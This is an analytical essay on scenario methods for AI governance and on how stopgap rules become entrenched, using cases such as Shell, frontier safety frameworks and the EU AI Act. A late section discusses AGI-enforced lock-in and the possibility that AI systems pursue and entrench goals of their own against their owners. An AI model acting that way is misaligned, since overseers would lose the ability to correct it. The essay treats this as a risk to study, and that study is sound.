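# Scenario methods for AI governance regimes that could become entrenched

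## What a governance scenario is and what it means for a regime to be entrenched

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for an uncertain future. Planners write several short accounts of how the world might develop and ask how a given policy would fare in each. A defence analyst in the United States began the practice after the Second World War, the oil company Shell made it famous in the 1970s, and governments now apply it to artificial intelligence.

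A governance regime is all the laws, standards, agreements, organisations and habits that together determine who may build and use AI, and on what terms. The regime for road traffic, for example, includes the highway code and the police, but also driving schools, insurers and the custom of letting a bus pull out. A governance gap exists where AI has made a matter important but no effective rule or responsible body covers it. Electric scooters created a similar gap in many cities when hire companies left them on the pavements before anyone had settled whether a scooter was a vehicle.

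A scenario is a plausible, internally consistent account of a future. People write scenarios to prepare for a future, not to predict it. A governance scenario is one in which the regime for AI is a main part of the story.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast states what will probably happen, often as a number, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. A couple planning an outdoor wedding a year ahead cannot get a useful forecast for the day, so they imagine a wet day and a dry day, check whether their plans would work in both, and hire a marquee. The wet-day scenario is useful even if the day turns out to be dry.

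A rain forecast draws on thousands of similar past days, but some questions have no such record, and nobody knows even the range of possible outcomes. Planners call this deep uncertainty. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives it as the reason for using scenarios, since collecting more data will not resolve it. Its five futures run from Slow Burn, in which AI progress slows and causes less disruption than expected, to Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks and racing takes priority over safety. The office assigns no likelihood to any of them. It also leaves out any action by the UK government, so that a department can test its own policy in each future. Because a governance scenario describes rules that people make, it also has to leave the reader's own decisions open while specifying what everyone else decides.

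Asking experts for probabilities is simpler than building scenarios but has gone badly, for reasons explained by Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios. AI experts disagree widely, and in one large survey their answers also changed with the wording of the question. Forecasters like to start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened, but there are no past events similar to the arrival of AI that transforms a whole society. The Forecasting Research Institute had domain experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on other questions) debate existential risks for months, and the two groups' estimates for AI did not converge. According to one analysis, participants in a 2019 tournament on AI progress at Metaculus, a public forecasting site, only narrowly beat chance. Another analysis, of a different set of AI questions, showed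 better results but likewise found that such questions are harder than most.

Forecasting is still useful alongside scenarios. Few strategies work in every scenario, as Convergence Analysis concedes, so someone must eventually judge which scenarios are likelier. A good set of scenarios shows which questions forecasters should try to answer. Forecasts can also be used as inputs to scenarios, as RAND, an American research institute, advises.

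### From Herman Kahn to Shell

In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, a young analyst at RAND, started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. According to Art Kleiner's *The man who saw the future*, in strategy+business, the writer Leo Rosten suggested calling them "scenarios". Film studios in nearby Hollywood had by then replaced that term with "screenplay". *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019) traces the word to the Italian commedia dell'arte, where a scenario held the plot together with instructions for the people behind the scenes.

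*The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967) defines a scenario as an attempt to describe a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. Kahn wanted to stop analysts from assuming that the future will resemble the present, and to make them work through details that an abstract argument lets them skip. Critics objected that scenarios might be so far from reality as to mislead. Kahn replied that nobody can be sure how far a scenario is from a reality that has not happened yet, and warned against considering only the most probable course of events, since history often takes one that most observers would have called implausible. The reply is fair, but it could also be used to defend a carelessly constructed scenario.

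Shell turned to scenarios because it had stopped trusting its forecasts. In 1965 it had introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead and, as Wack (1985) recalled in *Scenarios*, assumed a world of "more of the same". A first trial of scenarios at Shell's French company, where the economist Pierre Wack then worked, combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of French oil policy, into four scenarios, but the resulting advice was obvious and contradictory. After Wack moved to London, the first scenarios for the group's top managers covered a wide range of futures and each was consistent, but the managers could see nothing to do with them.

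Wack's team then sorted the oil-exporting countries by the size of their reserves and their ability to spend the income, and found none with plenty of both. Countries with a lot of oil and few uses for more money had little reason to pump as much as consumers wanted. Wack called a fact like this a predetermined element, meaning something that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. Wack compared it to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which will reach the cities downstream within days whatever people there expect.

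In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. The A scenarios began with a disruption of oil supply. Private enterprise responded in one, government intervened in another, and no solution was found in the last. The B scenarios assumed that enough energy would somehow appear, and were mainly meant to show managers how much that assumption required. The "three-miracles" scenario needed very large finds in all the oil provinces at once, producers happy to deplete their reserves for other people's benefit, and, because no spare capacity would be left, years without a war or an accident.

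The A family placed the disruption in 1975. It came in the autumn of 1973. Shell has had a reputation for foresight ever since, though Wack's own account is sober: in the months after the presentation, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios. (How far scenario work improves decisions in general is a matter for separate evidence.)

Two features of the Shell method have lasted. The first is that a scenario must above all be plausible. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) contrasts this with the American school, which had come to attach probabilities to its scenarios, and with a French school around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel, which asked what ought to happen. The second is that a scenario describes a future state, however the world got there. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014)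 traces this change to Wack at Shell and Ian Wilson at General Electric, whereas Kahn's scenario was a sequence of events. (Wilson's team did give its four futures probabilities.) People still use the word both ways, and for governance both are necessary. The end state shows what a regime looks like once it is in place, and the pathway, the sequence of events that leads there from the present, shows at which points somebody could still have stopped it.

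### The tests of a good set

Spaniol and Rowland collected 77 definitions of "scenario" from the planning literature and found the word "future" in 53 of them. The definitions also agree fairly well that a scenario is a possible, internally consistent story about outside forces, and that it belongs to a set of meaningfully different scenarios, so a story written without alternatives hardly qualifies.

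Planners usually apply five tests. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, state them precisely enough for a computer program to check, and try them on a simplified version of Shell's exercise with an oil cartel, an importing country, the importer's ally and a hostile neighbour. The possible futures differ in whether the cartel acts together and whether the region is at war. In the main story, war breaks out, the importer resupplies its ally, and the cartel responds with an embargo. The right-hand column below adds invented examples of failures from AI governance.

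| Test | What a scenario must do to pass | A scenario that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Every step can happen, and the actors have reasons for what they do. It need not be likely. | A leading state gives its best models to a rival for no benefit. |
| Internally consistent | The fixed rules of the subject hold at every moment. | A treaty body inspects every data centre, and no state admits inspectors. |
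| Relevant | Something the reader cares about ends differently from how it began. | A health ministry gets a story about chip exports in which nothing changes for hospitals. |
| Challenging | The outcome departs from what the organisation expects. | An agency that expects voluntary standards reads about voluntary standards. |
| Different from one another | The scenarios in the set differ in structure. | Three scenarios vary only the size of the same fine. |

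Let *s*₀ be the state of the world at the start and *s*ₘ the state after the last of *m* events. A story is consistent if every state from *s*₀ to *s*ₘ obeys the rules of the subject, and relevant if *s*ₘ(*v*) ≠ *s*₀(*v*) for at least one matter of concern *v*. It is challenging if at least one of the factors that separate the futures ends with a value other than the expected one. In the oil example, the story is inconsistent if the cartel splits after the embargo, because a divided cartel cannot keep an embargo in force. If the story stops before the embargo, it is irrelevant, because the importer can still buy as much oil as it could at the start, whether or not there has been a war.

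Defining these conditions exactly has drawbacks. This definition of relevance depends only on the last state, so a story in which a harmful regime governs AI for ten years and then disappears without trace would count as irrelevant, even to the people who lived through it. The challenge condition also excludes the future that the organisation already expects. Wack thought it essential to include that future, even though it rarely happens, because managers who cannot find their own outlook among the scenarios tend to reject the whole exercise. Wilkinson and Kupers describe the same difficulty in Shell's later years. A relevant scenario can be too familiar to teach anything, and a challenging one can be ignored. The number of scenarios also matters. With three, Shell's managers were tempted to treat the middle one as a best guess, and from 1989 two became the norm.

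### How often national AI strategies use scenarios

Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, found scenario development in 55% of the national AI strategies they studied. Expert panels (80%) and horizon scanning (65%), the systematic search for early signs of change, were more common. Cross-impact analysis, which examines how factors affect one another, appeared in 20%.

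The 55% figure is a rough estimate for the first generation of AI strategies, not for current ones. Azin and Zandhessami give their sample size as 15 to 20 strategies and list 20, so 55% would be 11 countries, at a time when more than 60 had published a strategy. They chose the countries for variety, not at random. Their coders also counted a method when a document used it without naming it, which probably raises the figure. Although the study covers the period up to 2025, every strategy listed dates from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT.

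### Path dependence, entrenchment and lock-in

A scenario can describe a regime in detail and leave out how long it would last. Path dependence is the way earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder. Once a country has settled on a wall socket design, manufacturers build appliances to fit it, and every appliance sold makes a new design more expensive to introduce, whether or not the old one was any good. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a similar point about technology in general, that coordination, sunk costs and routine often matter more than technical superiority, and that a small accident can start the process. Its AI example is the difference between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which customers reach only through the developer's servers. A developer can open a closed model later, but cannot recall an open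 model's files once thousands of people have copied them.

A regime is entrenched when it persists because replacing it has become very costly, or because the people who could replace it benefit from keeping it. Wall sockets are an example of the first cause. A voting system is an example of the second, since the members of parliament who could change it were elected under it. With money and a long transition, sockets can be replaced, but these do little when legislators want to keep the current rules.

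Lock-in is the extreme case of entrenchment, in which change is practically impossible for a very long time. The seven-day week comes close. Revolutionary France introduced a ten-day week in the 1790s but abandoned it within about a decade.

Writers on AI do not always distinguish these terms. *Why do we need social singularity?* uses "lock-in" for choices that are difficult to reverse. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, reserves it for choices that rule out the alternatives, but also applies "governance lock-in" to regulators' current focus on direct environmental effects, which a new law could broaden. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on how lock-in might come about, uses the term for periods of centuries or longer. The loose usage does some harm because it makes a regime that is hard to change sound impossible to change.

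Much of the current concern about AI is about entrenchment in the ordinary sense. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) argues for evaluating AI infrastructure before investments, dependencies and organisational routines make it hard to undo. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) applies this idea to Africa, where governments have had little say in the emerging rules for advanced AI and may have fewer options if they wait.

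In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly any intellectual work a person can, may make extreme forms of lock-in technologically feasible. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill lists AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power among the possible mechanisms, though he says he is not very confident that they will occur.

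### Which regime arrives, and whether anyone can change it

The British scenarios for 2030 address which regime might arrive, which is a separate question from whether people could later change it. A reader who dislikes one of the five futures cannot tell from the description whether leaving it would take a single election or a generation. A bad regime that the next government can repeal may do harm for a few years, while a mediocre one that nobody can remove keeps doing some harm every year. A planner who looks only at which regime arrives will put all their effort into preventing the worst-looking scenario, and may overlook a less alarming one that would last longer.

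Entrenchment can also be desirable. *Here Are The Pathways* describes the feature that becomes stable as "typically" negative, which allows for exceptions. Many constitutions deliberately entrench freedom of speech by requiring more than a simple majority to remove it, and this protection is valuable because a temporary majority cannot undo it. Inspections that kept dangerous AI systems in check might deserve similar protection, since they could otherwise lapse at the first change of government. But high costs and satisfied incumbents preserve bad rules just as well as good ones, and people who entrench a regime because they think it is good may be wrong, or may be right now but wrong in twenty years, when the technology has changed. Several constitutions offer a partial answer by protecting regular elections more firmly than any particular policy, so that people keep a means of correcting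 mistakes.

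## How a governance gap hardens into a lasting institution

People seldom leave a governance gap unfilled for long. Those who use a new AI system need to know who is responsible when it fails, and if no law specifies this, they rely on a promise, a contract clause or an exemption from an older rule. Many of these stopgaps disappear within a few years, but some outlive the people who wrote them, through a fairly regular process.

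### Five steps in an invented hospital

Suppose that hospitals start using an AI tool that listens to consultations and writes the doctor's notes. Health law doesn't cover machine-written notes, so the company that sells the tool fills the gap with a contract clause that requires doctors to check every note and makes them liable for mistakes. Hospitals then train staff to check notes, insurers set premiums on the assumption that doctors are liable, and rival sellers copy the clause because hospital lawyers already know it. After a few years, the sellers and insurers have good reason to defend it. When the health ministry finally drafts a regulation, its officials find an arrangement that seems to work tolerably and hardly anyone asking for another, so they copy the clause into law or leave the matter to contracts. By then, doctors may be skimming 60 notes a day, and their checks may catch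 few mistakes.

AI may keep opening governance gaps faster than anyone can fill them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI researchers could soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while elections, committee schedules and human thought stay at their current pace. It compares this to a century in which technology advanced as usual but people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In a small example of institutional delay from 2020, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration met to consider Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. The compressed century is a forecast, but gaps also open at today's speed, as when the EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act.

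Officials copy stopgaps because, in moments of unexpected change, adapting existing texts and frameworks is quicker than developing something new, as Stix (2021) points out in *Foundations for the Future*. Stix adds that new institutions are difficult to change once they exist, and that they constrain or catalyse whatever governments try next. Her evidence comes from research on institutions in general, since in 2021 almost no AI institutions were old enough to study.

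### Increasing returns

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) explains why an early choice can matter more over time. He uses "path dependence" only for processes in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely. Economists call this "increasing returns". The longer people stay with an option, the better it becomes compared with the alternatives they gave up.

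Pierson illustrates the idea with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. With *r* red and *b* black balls in the urn, the chance that the next ball is red is *r*/(*r* + *b*). This chance starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 if the first ball is red, and rises to 3/4 if the second is red too. The thousandth draw barely changes the proportion. Every run therefore settles on a stable mixture, but that mixture depends mostly on luck in the first few draws. Nobody can predict it beforehand, and a hundred runs would probably end in a hundred different mixtures.

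Pierson, following the economist Brian Arthur, names four conditions that produce the same pattern in rules as in the coloured balls, though the two don't behave exactly alike. The hospital clause meets all four. Setting up the checking procedure was expensive, and each further year of use spreads that cost. Staff have learned to work with the procedure. It is more useful to each hospital because insurers and other hospitals use it too. And anyone who expects it to become the standard has a reason to adopt it now, which helps make it the standard.

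Two economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, objected that this matters less than it seems. They argued that it makes little sense to call an outcome a mistake if nobody could have known at the time that another path was better, and that if somebody could have known, an investor would have backed the better path for the profit. Pierson accepts that this argument has considerable merit for firms choosing between products, but nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital for a better liability rule.

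Politics also corrects mistakes less reliably than markets do. Citizens have to obey a law even if they dislike it, whereas customers can switch to another product. The results of a law are hard to measure, so people can disagree for decades about whether it failed. Politicians focus on the next election. In 1981, for example, an adviser urged David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with Social Security's long-term financing. Stockman declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. The people who write rules may also deliberately make them hard to change, so that rivals who later win power cannot undo them.

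Governments have one advantage over markets because they can order everyone to switch at once. Pierson's example is Britain's move to metric measures, which worked because the main obstacle was getting everyone to change on the same day. He doubts that governments will often manage this when the switch itself is expensive.

### When reform stops paying

Suppose, using invented numbers, that replacing the stopgap with a better rule would benefit the public by 10 units a year. The minister responsible counts only the next five years, so reform is worth 5 × 10 = 50 to the minister whenever it happens. Switching costs 20 today, but the cost grows by 25% a year as more firms and agencies build around the stopgap, reaching 20 × 1.25<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years of delay.

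| Years of delay | Cost of switching | Gain the minister counts | Does reform pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 50 | Yes |
| 1 | 25.0 | 50 | Yes |
| 2 | 31.3 | 50 | Yes |
| 3 | 39.1 | 50 | Yes |
| 4 | 48.8 | 50 | Barely |
| 5 | 61.0 | 50 | No |

The turning point is ln(50/20) / ln(1.25), or about 4.1 years. By year 5, no minister with a five-year horizon will adopt the reform, even though the stopgap is no better than it was and the reform would do as much good as ever.

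A public that counted 30 years of benefits would value the reform at 300 and would still gain from it in year 12, when the cost reaches 291. From year 5 to year 12, the reform would therefore benefit the country, but the minister would have no reason to make it. Because the cost compounds, doubling the minister's horizon to ten years moves the last year in which reform is worthwhile for the minister only from year 4 to year 7.

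The example understates the case for reform because it holds the yearly gain at 10, whereas a rule for AI usually fits worse as the technology advances. If the gain grows by 10% a year, reform is worthwhile until year 7, even with the minister's short horizon. If it grows by 25%, as fast as the switching cost, reform remains worthwhile indefinitely. Rising switching costs therefore entrench a rule only if they rise faster than the harm the rule does.

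### Rules that change while their wording stays the same

A stopgap can keep its original wording and still have effects its drafters didn't intend. A minimum wage, for example, buys less every year if nobody adjusts it for inflation. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, use the term "drift" for cases where a policy's outcomes shift because nobody updates it to fit new circumstances. Hacker had used the idea in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) to question the belief that the American welfare state had hardly changed. Most programmes had survived attempts to cut them, but the risks people faced had changed.

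Drift suits anyone who gains from an outdated rule, because blocking an update is easier and much less visible than passing a law. AI offers many opportunities for drift. For example, some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's model in three years with 1/27 of the computation and, if the threshold stayed the same, might fall outside the rule.

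But drift also creates opponents. Galvin and Hacker followed four American policies that drifted over long periods. In each case, the original supporters had to adapt, while new groups formed to represent people the old policy now served badly. Because the old policy stayed in place, these groups mostly had to work around it. Major legislation eventually followed in health care and welfare, but not in labour law or disability insurance. Galvin and Hacker chose the four cases for their variety, so we can't infer from the even split how often drift ends in reform.

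Drift is one of four kinds of gradual change that Mahoney and Thelen (2010) distinguish in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*. Displacement replaces old rules with new ones. Layering adds new rules to the old ones, as when conservatives in Europe who could not abolish public pensions added voluntary private ones. Conversion keeps the wording of the rules but puts it to a new use. Mahoney and Thelen argue that the likely kind of change depends on whether defenders of the existing arrangement can block change and on how much room the rules leave for interpretation.

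| | Little room for interpretation | Much room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can block change** | Layering | Drift |
| **Defenders cannot block change** | Displacement | Conversion |

Conversion can turn a weak stopgap into a strong institution. In 1964 Congress created the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as a political compromise and made it weak more or less by design. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law broadly, which produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. But the law was loose enough that hostile officials could have done nothing.

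### The people who defend a stopgap

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In George Stigler's classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), an industry seeks out regulation and gets it designed for its own benefit. A few firms gain a lot from a favourable rule, while millions of customers each lose a little, so only the firms have enough at stake to attend the hearings. AI firms also know much more than the officials, and can help decide which issues those officials treat as priorities. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* cites research by Khanal and colleagues on how large technology firms exert this influence.

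Capture is hard to prove, though easy to allege, because a firm can gain from a rule it did not arrange. Some good rules happen to suit large companies. A demanding safety test, for example, may protect the public and also keep out small competitors that cannot afford it.

Regulators find a firm's objections much harder to ignore when people depend on its services. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from entire regions as a negotiating tactic. Such a threat has little force if people can switch to another supplier in a week. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* proposes a test for when they cannot. An AI system has become infrastructure when other organisations arrange their work around it, nobody can take part without access to it,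 and replacing it would cause serious disruption. A regulator then has to ask how easily users could leave the system, as well as whether it is accurate and fair. The test is conceptual and nobody has yet tried it on data, but it explains how a supplier can gain a say over the rules without lobbying.

Power gained in this way can reinforce itself. Pierson describes how a group with a small advantage may use it to change the rules and gain a larger one, until its opponents stop resisting. An outsider then sees no conflict and may mistake the opponents' silence for agreement.

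### Company promises that became law

Frontier safety frameworks are a good test of this account because they have gone through all five steps in about three years. In a framework, a company that builds the most capable AI models states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one. No law required them to, and a company could rewrite its framework at any time.

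States then passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) in The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

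The states have largely closed one governance gap, which was that nobody outside the companies could hold them to their promises. A developer that used to risk some bad publicity for dropping its framework now risks a fine. The other gap was that nobody outside the companies decided how much danger is acceptable, and on that question SB 53 mostly adopts the companies' own design. It requires a developer to describe the thresholds it uses to recognise a dangerous model, but lets the developer set them.

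Legislators had a reasonable case for relying on the companies' own frameworks. The science of testing models was unsettled, and a threshold written into California law in 2025 might have been outdated by 2027. The companies' documents were also the only templates anyone had tried. But companies now have a legal reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one.

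If the Illinois auditors check only whether a developer followed its own document, the audits will reward vague documents, and a new profession will earn its living from the existing design. If the auditors may also judge whether the document is good enough, their reports could gradually create an outside standard, much as the courts did for the employment commission. New York's revenue threshold could also drift. As the industry grows, the fixed dollar amount will cover more companies, but it will miss a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply.

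So far, the requirement to publish a framework is entrenched, but only weakly. Developers have good reason to write one document that satisfies all three states, and each new state that copies the requirement makes a different approach harder to adopt. But these are ordinary statutes, which a legislature can amend by a simple majority. Illinois has already required more than publishing a framework, which counts against the view that the companies have simply written their own terms into law.

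### The opposite worry about the EU AI Act

The European Union began designing its own AI rules early. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. The Centre for Future Generations fears that the Act is premature and could commit institutions to an approach that does not match how AI develops. It also expects the Act to be difficult to amend, and notes that it largely leaves out defence, labour market disruption and the concentration of power.

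The Act's history supports part of this. The first draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, which suits a program that screens job applicants but not a model with many possible uses. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models and kept the original categories, which is a clear instance of layering. They also let the Commission update the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold for the most capable models without a new law. This power guards against drift if the Commission uses it.

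The Act has been easier to reopen than the Centre for Future Generations expected. In November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package, the Commission proposed to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. They would apply no later than December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. A delay shows that the timetable is flexible, but it does not change the risk categories, which the critics consider a poor fit. It may still keep down the cost of later reform, because companies that expect another delay will put off investing in compliance. Companies that prepared on time bear the cost of the delay and may be slower to believe the next deadline.

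The American states and the EU have run into the same difficulty from opposite sides. David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): when a technology is young, people can easily change its course but don't know enough to choose well, and by the time they do, change has become expensive.

### How long temporary and permanent rules last

An expiry date could ease this difficulty by forcing a fresh decision after people have learned more, but governments can also keep renewing a temporary rule without settling the questions it left open. In 1998, members of the World Trade Organization agreed temporarily not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded software. Ministers extended the moratorium repeatedly, although India, South Africa and Indonesia complained that it cost developing countries revenue and members never settled what counts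 as an electronic transmission. In 2024 they extended it again, until 31 March 2026 at the latest.

The WTO moratorium stayed in place for more than a quarter of a century, although a single determined member could have ended it by refusing to renew it. The expiry date gave opponents a bargaining chip every few years, which a permanent rule would not have done. Meanwhile, supporters stopped relying on renewals and wrote permanent bans on the same duties into regional trade agreements, including the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada. Those bans would remain in force if the moratorium expired, because a sunset clause covers only the text that contains it and others can copy the rule without the clause.

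Rules meant to be permanent often don't last as long as expected. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) covers national constitutions since 1789 and finds that half are gone before they reach 20 years, and only about one in five reaches 50. Constitutions tend to last longer if they are more detailed, if more groups took part in writing them, and if they are easier to amend. Making a constitution rigid is therefore a poor way to preserve it, because people who cannot amend it may throw it out.

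The lifespan of constitutions is a useful base rate to set against the assumption that an AI regime will last forever, but it probably understates how long regimes survive, because a country can replace its constitution and keep the same courts, ministries and ruling families. Organisations can also outlast constitutions. Pierson reports a study by Theda Skocpol of American voluntary associations that had each enrolled more than 1% of the population at some time. Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still above that level a century or more after their founding. The study covered only associations that had grown large, so this figure overstates how long organisations usually last. A fair starting assumption is that an AI regime will last for decades, with a wide margin of error in both directions.

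### How advanced AI could change the odds

Regimes have usually ended because people stopped upholding them. Generals changed sides, founders died, and their successors believed in something else. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could remove these causes. A digital system can preserve a detailed description of goals without losing any of it. An institution run by such systems could, with enough investment, pursue those goals faithfully until something outside stopped it. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution together and gave it the means to defend itself, nothing outside would be strong enough to stop it, and it could last for millions of years.

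MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how this might begin on a smaller scale. A dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can desert, but an automated army and civil service would end that dependence. The regime could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal model and repeatedly replace its AI workforce from it, so that loyalty never faded between generations. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection would help it find dissenters. Democracies could bind themselves by less coercive means. For example, two states might have AI systems enforce a treaty between them, and set it up to continue even if both came to regret it. A world government, if one formed, would have no rival state that could overthrow it or give its citizens an example of a better arrangement.

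All of this assumes that the AI systems do what their owners want. MacAskill and Moorhouse say there is no widely agreed solution to that problem. A dictator who replaces his generals with machines but solves it badly still cannot rely on his forces. That should not reassure everyone else much, since the machines might entrench goals of their own.

Perfect copying may also preserve less than it seems to. Mahoney and Thelen stress that no rule is precise enough to cover every situation, and that much institutional change occurs in the gap between a rule and its interpretation. Americans, for example, have preserved the text of their constitution very well while changing what it permits. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reasonably answer that an AI system could carry far more detail than a text, and that the institution could consult it about cases the founders never imagined. This solves the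 problem of lost information, but it leaves open the harder question of whether the founders' goals contain a definite answer for a world they could not imagine.

A further objection is that people react when they start to lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises two scenarios of gradual disempowerment, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which people slowly lose influence to AI systems, each harm makes the next one worse, and almost nothing pushes back. The essay argues that real societies notice what is happening to them, quarrel about it and organise, and that even the expectation of powerful AI could set off a conflict before the technology arrives. It acknowledges that its historical parallels are mainly heuristic. Still, the criticism applies to any account of entrenchment that covers only the beneficiaries, including a careless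 use of the five steps above.

Resistance has mattered in the past largely because rulers needed the people who resisted. Strikes work if the economy needs workers, and mutinies work if the army needs soldiers. Public opposition is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a regime could entrench itself in this way soon, but a weaker reason to expect that people could remove a regime that had already automated its army. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend setting up safeguards against concentrated power before an intelligence explosion, while many countries and companies still have something to bargain with. The rules in force when such tools arrive may include stopgaps that nobody meant to be permanent, and those who benefit from them would then have a new way to keep them in place.

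## Building four futures from two uncertainties

Nobody yet knows which of today's AI rules will become entrenched, or what sort of world they will have to work in. Planners could write far more scenarios about this than a minister would read. They usually limit the number to four by choosing two uncertainties and treating each as an axis between opposite extremes. Crossing the two axes makes a grid, and each quadrant becomes a scenario.

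*The current state of scenario development* (2007) credits the grid to Pierre Wack at Shell in the 1970s and calls it the default technique among consultants. The credit is slightly odd, because Wack's early grid in France produced poor advice and he did not use a grid to build his famous 1972 scenarios. Two later books, Peter Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View* (1991) and Kees van der Heijden's *Scenarios* (1996), made the grid popular.

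### From a list of drivers to four corners

British officials can learn the method from the Government Office for Science's manual, *The Futures Toolkit* (2024). A group first agrees on a question and a date, usually ten to twenty years ahead. It then lists the drivers, or forces changing the subject, under headings such as politics, economics and technology, so that nobody forgets a whole area. "Sustained economic growth in China" is a useful entry, while "the economy" is too vague.

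Next, the group sorts the drivers by how much they matter and how uncertain their outcome is. Suppose that a health ministry wants to know who will set the rules for AI in its hospitals in 2036. Its chart might contain these entries, which are invented for illustration:

| Driver | Importance | Outcome | What the ministry does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population is ageing | High | Fairly certain | Acts on it now |
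| The number of developers who can build the best models | High | Uncertain | Uses it for scenarios |
| Agreement on common rules among the major powers | High | Uncertain | Uses it for scenarios |
| The price of electricity | Low | Uncertain | Keeps watching it |
| The end of an old software contract | Low | Certain | Sets it aside |

A critical uncertainty is a driver that matters greatly and whose future state is unknown. GO-Science suggests collecting at least ten. The group describes each one as a line between two opposite outcomes, sorts the lines into two categories, such as technological and social, and votes for the most important and uncertain line in each. The two winning lines become the axes of a grid whose corners are the four futures. GO-Science's worksheet allows 45 to 60 minutes for these steps, then 15 minutes per corner to imagine work, politics and daily life, and half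 an hour to name the futures.

Ten uncertainties can form 45 pairs, and each pair would produce a different set of four worlds, so a short vote on which pair to use settles most of what the planners will consider. Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues (2024), in *N-Factorial Scenarios*, cite two other researchers' warning that giving everyone an equal say can turn scenario building into "an exercise in regression toward the mean". To counter this, planners in the intuitive logics school of scenario planning invite "remarkable people", outsiders with unconventional but well-informed views, to challenge the group's thinking (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019, *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*). They also leave the organisation that will use the scenarios out of the story, as the British scenarios for 2030 do.

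The two axes have to vary independently. If a shop chose "wet or dry summer" and "strong or weak umbrella sales", one corner would be a wet summer in which nobody buys umbrellas, and the grid would contain only two plausible scenarios. George Wright and George Cairns give a test for this in their 2011 textbook. If the group finds any corner implausible, the two factors depend on each other, and the group should merge them and use the next factor on the list as the second axis.

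Merging uncertainties can exclude futures that are easy to imagine. In GO-Science's own example, a study of British society in 2050, one axis runs from low to high "growth and tech progress" and combines three smaller uncertainties. At the high end, productivity grows steadily, low-carbon transport is cheap and builders put up efficient houses. None of the four scenarios covers a future in which the economy booms but petrol cars remain the cheapest way to travel.

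GO-Science also advises against giving pleasant names to scenarios one prefers and unpleasant names to those one dislikes. This advice is hard to follow; two of the study's four worlds ended up with unpleasant names, the Self-Preservation Society and the Atomised Society.

Van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006), in *Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique*, followed professional futurists at a Dutch planning institute for two years and found that agreeing on two axes did not bring their views together, although advocates of the method often claim it does. Some futurists treated the axes as a backbone, others as a scaffold or a foundation. Colleagues can agree on a grid without agreeing on much else, including whether the axes should remain in the finished scenarios.

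### The four worlds of the Council on Foreign Relations

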